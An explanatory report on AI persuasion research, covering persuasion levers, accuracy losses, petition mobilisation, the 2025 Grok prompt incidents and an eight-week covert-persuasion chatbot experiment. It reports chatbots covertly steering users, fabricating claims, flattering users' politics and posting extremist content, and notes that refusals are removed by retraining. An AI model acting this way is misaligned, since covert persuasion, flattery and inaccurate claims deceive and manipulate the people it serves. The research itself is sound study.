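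That conclusion needs some qualification, because the small model relied on OpenAI's technology. The reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service for developers. Anyone who wanted to be independent of OpenAI would need an open-weight reward model, which might choose worse replies. They would also need the data, and 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000 in wages at £12 an hour, the participants' pay in the contest with experts. Few individuals could afford that, but a national campaign or a government easily could. By March 2025, the newer GPT-4o reached 11.8 points without any reward model, well above the small model's 9.

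Simulated listeners could make the human data unnecessary. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes how to train an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters on 1,800 invented scenarios. In each scenario, a larger model plays a listener with a hidden personality, another copy of the larger model judges the conversation, and the training reinforces whatever worked best. The persuader may learn the quirks of the simulated listener, so the builder still needs to test it on real people.

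Refusals are a weak barrier in open-weight models because anyone who can retrain a model can remove them. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a version of Llama that another developer had already altered to refuse less often. It still refused to make texts more persuasive until they trained it on conspiracy websites.

Building a competently persuasive model does not require a leading laboratory's resources, though those laboratories still have an advantage in building the most persuasive ones. Most people who want a persuasive chatbot can more easily rent a leading model and write it a good prompt, but they then depend on the owner's rules and on which requests the model will carry out. As of December 2025, there was little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the levers study by the UK AI Security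 Institute (AISI), which took part in the research.

### What to put in the prompt

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight prompts. The simplest told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the user's moral values or to point out that other people agree. One told it to use *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and argues only later.

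The information prompt was an instruction to give facts, studies and expert opinions that the user was unlikely to know. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, 27% more than the plain prompt's 8.3. The next-best prompt beat the plain prompt by 1.4 points, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain one. That doesn't make them bad techniques, since human canvassers have changed minds with deep canvassing, and the researchers note that people may find an AI less empathic than a person.

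The information prompt increased persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did for the Llama models, and it requires no data or training.

### Personal details and the GPT-4 debates

Many fears about AI persuasion concern *microtargeting*, which means tailoring arguments to one person or a small group. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made the idea famous with its claims about the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. A chatbot could in principle do this tailoring for millions of people at once.

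Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising persuasion. They added the user's starting opinion and reasons to the prompt, trained persuasive models on conversations paired with personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. In the last two, these details included age, gender, education, party and trust in AI. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than one point.

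An earlier experiment seemed to find a much larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant defended an assigned side against an assigned opponent, either another person or GPT-4. The debates lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

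When people debated GPT-4 with the information, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without it. *Odds* are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30% of people who debate a human finish above a certain point on the agreement scale, their odds of doing so are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which means that 44% of people who debate GPT-4 would finish above the same point.

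The 81.2% reflects changes in both the opponent and the information, so it does not measure the effect of personalisation alone. GPT-4 without personal information had odds 21.9% higher than a human opponent's, a difference that could be chance. The effect of the information is the ratio of the two results, 1.812 ÷ 1.219, an increase of about 49%. Salvi and colleagues at first reported this increase as statistically significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected uncertainty range runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment cannot establish that personal information helped GPT-4. A small benefit like the one in the levers study would fit within that range.

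If profiles gave GPT-4 a real and large benefit in the debates, differences in study design might explain it. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't pile up facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more. The software also assigned participants a side to defend, so their messages revealed little about their own beliefs. A profile could give GPT-4 information that the debate didn't. In the levers study, people discussed their own opinions, and a model could adapt to those without a profile.

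In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024) argue for asking which way of using personal information works best and how much it adds, rather than whether personalisation can work, because such information gives a persuader more options without removing any. The levers study answers these questions for a short questionnaire and a few sentences of explanation. Neither experiment gave a model anything like the months of private conversations that a chatbot with a memory may hold.

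### More claims, more errors

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall it rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the figure varied widely:

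| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of other prompts, GPT-4o (March 2025) | Higher | Fell from 78% to 62% |
| Information prompt instead of other prompts, GPT-4.5 | Higher | Fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment, and from 82% to 72% in another |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 pp | Fell by 12.5 points |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 pp | Fell by 2.2 points |
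| Training on successful conversations, Llama models | No clear change | Rose by 4.9 points |

Newer models were not always more accurate. In one of the experiments, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older.

The researchers also estimated the effect of using every method at once. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose set-ups were predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and moved people who had started out opposed by about 26 points. They contained 22.5 fact-checkable claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, while an average conversation contained 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about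 sixteen accurate claims instead of five.

The trade-off would be more worrying if false claims persuaded people better than true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But in a broader analysis that accounted for the total number of claims, set-ups with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive.

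AISI's possible explanation is that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually uses up the reliable ones and turns to weaker material. If so, a model with better knowledge could make more claims before its accuracy fell.

### Chatbots that back a candidate

People may hold firmer opinions about a well-known politician than about a policy. In experiments during three election campaigns, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary by Nature Asia (2025).

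In the American experiment on the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot for about six minutes. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Science News reported that chatbots in Canada and Poland moved people who preferred the other candidate by roughly 10 points. Americans had heard so much about Harris and Trump that a chatbot may have had little new to tell them.

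Lin and colleagues describe the effects as larger than those usually found for video advertisements, though voters spent six minutes with the model, longer than they spend on most advertisements.

Facts and evidence, such as arguments about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's character, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) also note this gap. They suggest that a persuader exploits imbalances in the model's knowledge, and that errors can spread unevenly even when the model is instructed to be truthful. An operator who runs two chatbots on the same model, with the same rule about honesty, may therefore still mislead one group of users more than the other.

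### From opinions to actions

All these results concern what people say they think, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Their two preregistered experiments gathered 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. AI models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to get each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

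The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, they raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. They also increased donations to the organisations by 4.9% of a bonus payment, or about 8p. In a task where people could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, participants made 2.3 more clicks, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

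The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other experiment. These figures compare ways of persuading people, so they do not mean that individuals sign petitions regardless of their opinions. They are also imprecise because there are so few data points. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the 15 combinations and −0.6 to 0.8 for the eight strategies, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

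The information prompt was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the other techniques increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points, and helping people plan how they would act increased them by 21.2 points. People's ratings of how much they had learned correlated with changes in opinion in both experiments (at least 0.85), but not with signing.

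Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues explain this using political science's distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons may just need a reason to sign today rather than more facts.

Surveys of attitudes can easily miss persuasion that changes what people do. A supporter who rates a petition at 95 out of 100 has almost no room to move up the scale, but can still go from doing nothing to signing.

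The findings also limit how far the levers study applies. It ranked methods by how well they changed opinions, and a campaign that wanted signatures or donations might do better with a different prompt. It is also uncertain whether the reward model would help such a campaign, because it was trained to predict changes in ratings and may not pick the replies that get people to act. The loss of accuracy could be smaller for mobilisation, since a chatbot talking to a sympathetic user has less need to make many claims.

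Other conclusions from attitude research hold up better. Conversations with AI affect opinions and actions, and AI's lead over professional canvassers extended to small donations. All eight strategies increased signing by 16 to 24 points, so for this purpose the choice of technique mattered less than getting people to talk at all. Political conversations are rare in ordinary chatbot use.

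## The Grok incidents of 2025 and the power of a chatbot's owner

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included politics in its replies to people who had asked about something else. People can use Grok in its own app or on Musk's social network X, where they tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. xAI both owns Grok and operates it there.

### "White genocide" in May 2025

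At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok answered X users' questions that day about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about violence against white farmers in South Africa. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was highly controversial. Musk had repeated that claim, and the Trump administration had just admitted a small group of white South Africans as refugees. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers, according to Czopek's (2025) PolitiFact fact-check, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

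The instruction seems to have controlled what Grok wrote about more than what it concluded. In the baseball reply, for instance, Grok added that South African courts had called the genocide narrative "imagined".

Golbeck suspected a fixed instruction because the replies kept making nearly identical points, while a chatbot's output normally varies. She guessed that whoever wrote it had mistakenly made the answer appear far more often than intended. According to SpaceDaily, one user received a reply from Grok saying that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Chatbots can produce false accounts of their own instructions, so this was poor evidence, but xAI confirmed the main point on Thursday evening. An employee had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review of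 code changes.

By then Grok had stopped posting about South Africa. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. These measures restrain an employee acting without permission, but they don't prevent a change that the company's leaders want.

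xAI had blamed an employee before. In February, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's prompt, which it now published. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The other told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted that people with surnames like Steinberg repeatedly appeared in "anti-white" activism, named Adolf Hitler as the person best suited to deal with them, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI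 removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused Grok's replies in the evening.

xAI blamed old, discarded instructions for the posts, rather than the new ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model added the old instructions to the text Grok received. Engineers found the harmful lines by *ablation*, removing parts of a system to see which one causes a behaviour. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others were instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. xAI said these lines together led Grok to repeat whatever extremism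 a thread already contained. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, which is roughly when the Grok account began to disown its posts.

The explanation fits Grok's replies to provocateurs well. Engadget also mentions cases where Grok brought up Nazism without such prompting, and the explanation fits those less well.

It also does not settle which layer was at fault. In *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the prompt cannot push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, the prompt set off the July posts, but weak safety training made them possible.

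### How far Grok's political answers moved

Both scandals lasted hours or days. The New York Times looked for a longer trend by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used since May, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A few lines of instructions could therefore shift many answers, though not all in the direction Musk wanted.

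Some changes closely followed Musk's complaints. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. In June, after Grok had called right-wing violence deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the prompt of 6 July, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. When a user asked what the greatest threat to Western civilization was, Grok named misinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

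People on X got the slanted version of Grok by default, but business customers could avoid it. xAI sold them a version without the editorial instructions, and The Decoder reports that its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. AFP describes a test in which it did this when asked to name, in one word, the side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, though it did not cite Musk in most of AFP's tests. xAI said that nobody had asked for this, and that the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, so it looked up those of xAI or Musk. The company then added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. An owner's views can evidently influence a chatbot's answers even when the prompt does not mention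 them.

Later measurements are harder to interpret. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on 20 scenarios, from −100 for the most conservative answers to +100 for the most liberal. Seven models averaged between +19 and +39, while Grok averaged −7.8. Grok's slight lean to the right could be chance, because its scores varied widely and the 95% range runs from about −22 to +7.

An average may also be the wrong measure, because a chatbot can give different answers to users with different politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a chatbot about abortion, and pressed it twice for a direct answer. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 took a position in February 2026, it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals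 and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with liberals, who got answers between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still agreed with strong conservatives, who got answers averaging 0.8.

With refusals counted as a neutral 5, the overall average fell only slightly, from 5.1 to 4.7. Frequent refusals pull the average toward 5, so a chatbot that refuses 80% of the time and otherwise averages 1 would score 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, which looks moderate. Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended the change. The February conversations were not part of his preregistered study, and nobody can repeat them because Grok 3 is no longer available.

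All these tests measure what Grok wrote. Nobody recorded what readers believed before and after reading it, so the incidents show that an owner can change within hours what people read, but not that the change persuaded anyone. Velez and colleagues did measure people's opinions when an AI had a hidden instruction, and found only a small shift.

### What users could do

The replies in May were easy to notice because they were absurd and anyone on X could see them. Users couldn't read the system prompt, which xAI published only afterwards, but they could complain, and the replies stopped within about a day. A subtler instruction that applied only to conversations about Africa or farming might have lasted much longer.

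In July, users could have read the "politically incorrect" line on GitHub before the antisemitic posts appeared, but not the lines that xAI later blamed. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the "not afraid to offend" wording appeared nowhere in the repository's published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he urged the company to automate the updates so that they happened whenever a new prompt went live.

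Complaints worked again in July, but they also worked for people who thought Grok was too progressive, since the fixes Musk promised addressed their complaints. Users who complain have influence mainly when a scandal embarrasses the owner or the owner already agrees with them.

The shift that Timoneda measured in 2026 would have been nearly impossible for a user to notice. Someone who asks about abortion sees one reply, and would have to pose as a person with different politics to discover that the chatbot treats others differently. Slant is easier to check in public text, because anyone can compare two pages. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. Wikipedia only reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

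A private user can always switch to another chatbot, but this only helps someone who has noticed a problem. It also doesn't help people who read Grok's public replies to others on X.

### What a published prompt reveals

| What the owner changes | Whether a published prompt reveals it |
|---|---|
| The standing instructions | Yes, if the company publishes every version promptly |
| Instructions that other software adds | Only if the company publishes those too; xAI had not published the ones it blamed in July |
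| Search and other tools | Often not; Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools |
| Filters that block a question or alter an answer | No |
| Post-training | No; the model can change while the prompt stays the same word for word |

Few companies offer even this partial check. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that Anthropic and xAI published their chatbots' prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies disclosed none for their leading systems. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish them. Either xAI had stopped by then or he did not count it.

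A published prompt is most useful when the chatbot's owner has a stake in the topic. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models to comply with US export controls. The prompt for a later model, Claude Opus 5, tells it to confirm the suspension if asked and to give a fair account of the controls without sharing personal opinions. Because the prompt is public, readers can judge whether that instruction is even-handed.

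Companies disclose less about the layers below. xAI, OpenAI, Google and three other companies scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### Owners' own rules and outside audits

Some owners publish rules that limit what they may do with a model, but these rules are promises that the owners can rewrite. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec barred the company's models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

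The companies also test their own chatbots. OpenAI grades answers to about 500 prompts written with five different slants, and Anthropic asks Claude to argue opposite sides of the same question. In both tests, each conversation is a single question and answer, so they don't measure whether the answers change once a chatbot has learned something about the user.

Timoneda's audit of 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems suggests that a company's choices affect how its chatbot answers political questions. OpenAI's model gave strong liberals answers on abortion averaging 8.4 and strong conservatives answers averaging 4.8. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else, though the positions it took fell on both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic both profess neutrality. The same systems readily agreed with users about pineapple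 on pizza, so their restraint on abortion comes from how the companies built them, not from an inability to adapt.

An outsider who only wants to know whether a chatbot has changed can use a cheaper method. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, ask a model the same open-ended questions at two different times and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measure how similar the average old answer is to the average new one. Then they shuffle the old and new answers together many times and count how often chance alone produces groups at least as different:

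*p* = (shuffles at least as different as the real groups) ÷ (all shuffles).

The method flags a change if *p* is below 0.05. In a test with Grok 4's real system prompt, it detected all 37 altered prompts and raised no false alarms in 13 unaltered cases.

The method needs answers from before the change, so it would miss a slant that was there from the start. It also cannot distinguish propaganda from a routine update. At that threshold, someone who checked one topic every week would get two or three false alarms a year (52 × 0.05 = 2.6). Still, researchers could have dated each shift in Grok without xAI's help if they had been running such checks.

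### Pressure from governments

Governments also have an interest in a model's answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. The order covers only government purchases, but it could also affect the models the public uses, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for one customer.

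China regulates what chatbots tell the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. To test models for this, a technical standard from 2024 requires companies to assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Companies must also assemble at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system. It may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a model that simply avoided politics would fail.

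Governments can also act against a chatbot after it produces output they object to. In July 2025, a Turkish court approved restrictions on Grok after it generated insults about President Erdogan, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

### Whether persuasive AI favours its suppliers or small campaigns

The changes to Grok affected people who had come for information, but an owner's control also matters when campaigns rent a model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if AI is more persuasive than human experts, as it was in their experiments, who wins a contest of persuasion may depend on who can use the best systems. Rich companies, parties and states might get them first. But even if everyone had equal access, the suppliers would gain power, because they decide which positions their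 models can be used to promote.

A model's owner could put a customer at a disadvantage without openly refusing service. If two campaigns on opposite sides of a referendum rented the same model, the owner could train it to write shorter, vaguer replies for one of them. Limiting the length and speed of AI's replies was enough to erase its lead over the coached debaters. The disadvantaged campaign might never find out, since it would see only its own conversations.

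Suppliers also largely determine whether the arguments are true, because listeners are bad at judging this. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also raise a more hopeful possibility. If skilled persuasion becomes cheap, small charities and grassroots groups could compete with richer rivals. A village campaign against a new road could not afford professional canvassers, but almost anyone can afford a chatbot subscription. However, chatbots only make the arguing cheaper, and a large budget or a famous name still helps to win people's attention.

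The two arguments are compatible. Cheap AI could narrow the gap between a small charity and a large one while making both dependent on the same few companies. How much power those companies gain depends on what alternatives campaigns have. A campaign that suspects unequal treatment can try a rival's model or run an open-weight one. Campaigns have good reason to compare models, since they can test one before using it and measure the results. The people a campaign's chatbot talks to usually don't know which model it runs on, let alone what its instructions are.

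## Eight weeks with a chatbot secretly told to argue

Users spotted Grok's instruction about South Africa within hours because South Africa came up in replies about baseball. An owner who wanted to change opinions would more likely write an instruction that applied only when the subject was relevant to the conversation. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with that kind of instruction and measured its users' opinions over eight weeks.

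### How the experiment worked

In the summer of 2026 the researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to try a new chatbot, and 4,423 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, signed up. The chatbot had most of the features people expect from a commercial product, including web search, file uploads, voice conversations and a daily news digest. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5.

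For four weeks the chatbot had no instruction about the experiment's main topic. The researchers paid people to do small tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then divided 3,160 active users at random into three groups:

- The covert group (1,422 people) got a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. Supporters got objections and opponents got arguments in favour.
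- The control group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The overt group (632 people) also kept the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view.

During the eight weeks, which ended on 28 September, everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

Basic income suited the experiment because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

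The model had secret instructions to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences making its case as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation, and was to leave the subject alone if no opening arose. A second AI model judged whether each mention sounded natural, and the software deleted forced-sounding closing paragraphs before the user saw them.

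Arguing against basic income discreetly was harder than arguing for it. In early tests, the model raised the subject four times as often when told to argue for it as when told to argue against it. The researchers rewrote the instruction until the two versions were nearly even in tests, but the gap partly returned in live use. People whose chatbot favoured basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose chatbot opposed it. The chatbot's objections also tended to begin by conceding the policy's benefits.

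### Covert and overt persuasion side by side

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in the share supporting $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 pp, which could be chance | 21 pp |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
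| Typical amount of text about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 words | 212 words |

One overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect is barely statistically significant, with a 95% range from almost exactly zero to 0.069. It meets the threshold because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which covers only movement towards the side the chatbot argued. They also asked a single question about basic income in seven weekly surveys, and found no detectable effect in any week and no sign that one was building up.

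### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot rarely got the chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to see at least one. After five weeks only a third had, so for all three groups they added an economics story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching the same share of people without those additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

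Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Because of the secret instruction, an additional 51% of the group encountered the chatbot's argument. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the overt conversation, the average for the whole group would have been

0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD.

The measured average effect was only 0.034 SD. Dividing that by 0.51 gives an effect of contact of about 0.07 SD, roughly a fifth of the overt effect. So rarity halved the effect, and something else reduced it by a further factor of five.

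Much of that is probably because the chatbot wrote so little. A sentence or two about basic income in a reply about household budgets gives the user few facts and no reason to raise an objection for the chatbot to answer. The earlier experiments in which AI was so persuasive used long conversations full of claims.

Timing also put the covert version at a disadvantage, because people in the overt group rated their views immediately after the conversation, while people in the covert group might have last heard the argument weeks before. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to argue in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect of contact was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. With a one-week window, it was 0.087 SD. Some of the persuasion seems to have worn off within days, but the figures are only suggestive because users' own behaviour determined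 who was in these groups.

Hearing the argument more often made no visible difference. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would offer. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded. Both averages are low and close together, so this is weak evidence about what twenty such conversations would do.

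The models were able to persuade people in a separate test with 1,000 paid participants, where a single conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

A pilot on another subject helps to separate the effects of secrecy and brevity. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid the same users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half of the users, they secretly instructed it to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms and steer web searches towards favourable sources. The other half got a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the covert campaign about basic income. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks and too small to distinguish from chance after nine. The researchers had not preregistered the pilot, but it suggests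 that a hidden instruction can work fairly well when the user is already talking about the subject.

### How often politics comes up

Basic income was easier to bring up than most political subjects. On the researchers' platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems and 4.5% concerned everyday money and work, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Only 0.74% were about the midterm elections, even though these were a few weeks away.

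Commercial chatbots show a similar pattern. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

If 100 million Americans each had eight conversations a week, about the covert group's average, even 0.51% would be about four million conversations about elections every week, and 0.01% would be 80,000 requests for voting advice. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans use AI for information about elections, and that some chatbots get voting facts wrong or recommend candidates.

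People mostly want information rather than advice from these conversations, and they ask for more of it as an election approaches, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to the weeks that matter most to a campaign. Because people mostly want information, a slant would mostly reach them through the choice of facts, which is harder to recognise than an endorsement.

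The people who bring up politics with a chatbot would give its owner the most chances to influence them. They are also likely to follow politics most closely, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

### What users noticed

The covert group became slightly more suspicious. On a five-point scale, they agreed more than the control group that the chatbot felt biased (by about 0.12 points) and that it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13). This is equivalent to one user in eight moving up a full point. They were also less willing to recommend the chatbot (by about 0.13 points) or to keep using it (by about 0.14).

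Hiding the argument does not seem to have produced more persuasion for the same amount of suspicion. In the covert group, attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, while the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade rose by 0.128, nearly four times as much. For the overt conversation, the figures were 0.36 and 1.55, which is about the same ratio. The comparison is rough because the scales measure different things.

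Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would lose business by secretly persuading its users, because they would leave. They base this on what people said they would do. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though participants were paid for ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to stay. Real users who say they would leave may find it hard to do so, especially if the chatbot holds years of their notes.

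The slight rise in average suspicion ratings also doesn't show what the chatbot was promoting. Regular outside audits, which Velez and colleagues recommend, could reveal it, but only if the auditors asked about subjects that triggered the instruction, such as money or work.

### Whether survey experiments exaggerate the danger

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracy, because they guarantee a persuasive conversation that rarely happens in ordinary life. Their data support this well for a chatbot that has to wait for an opening and then say very little. Whether the argument holds for other chatbots depends on several features of the experiment.

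The issue probably made persuasion easier, because few Americans had a settled view of basic income, and Simon considers changing an existing view even harder than getting someone's attention. A passing remark would probably do less on abortion or a presidential candidate. The payments and suggested topics also helped, by giving the chatbot more chances to argue than it would have in normal use.

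However, an owner could slant a chatbot's answers on politics in general rather than on one issue. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each. If 5.75% of those conversations had touched on politics, as in Anthropic's data, a chatbot that generally leaned left or right would have had 3.7 opportunities to influence each person, compared with the 2.2 conversations in which the experimental chatbot mentioned basic income. The user would have raised the subject each time, so a long answer would have seemed normal. But a broad slant affects answers to many questions, which gives auditors more chances to detect it.

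The restrained prompt biases the result in the opposite direction and may be the most important limitation. The social media pilot suggests that a chatbot that argues at length is much more persuasive, but only among people who are discussing the subject, which the researchers had paid participants to do.

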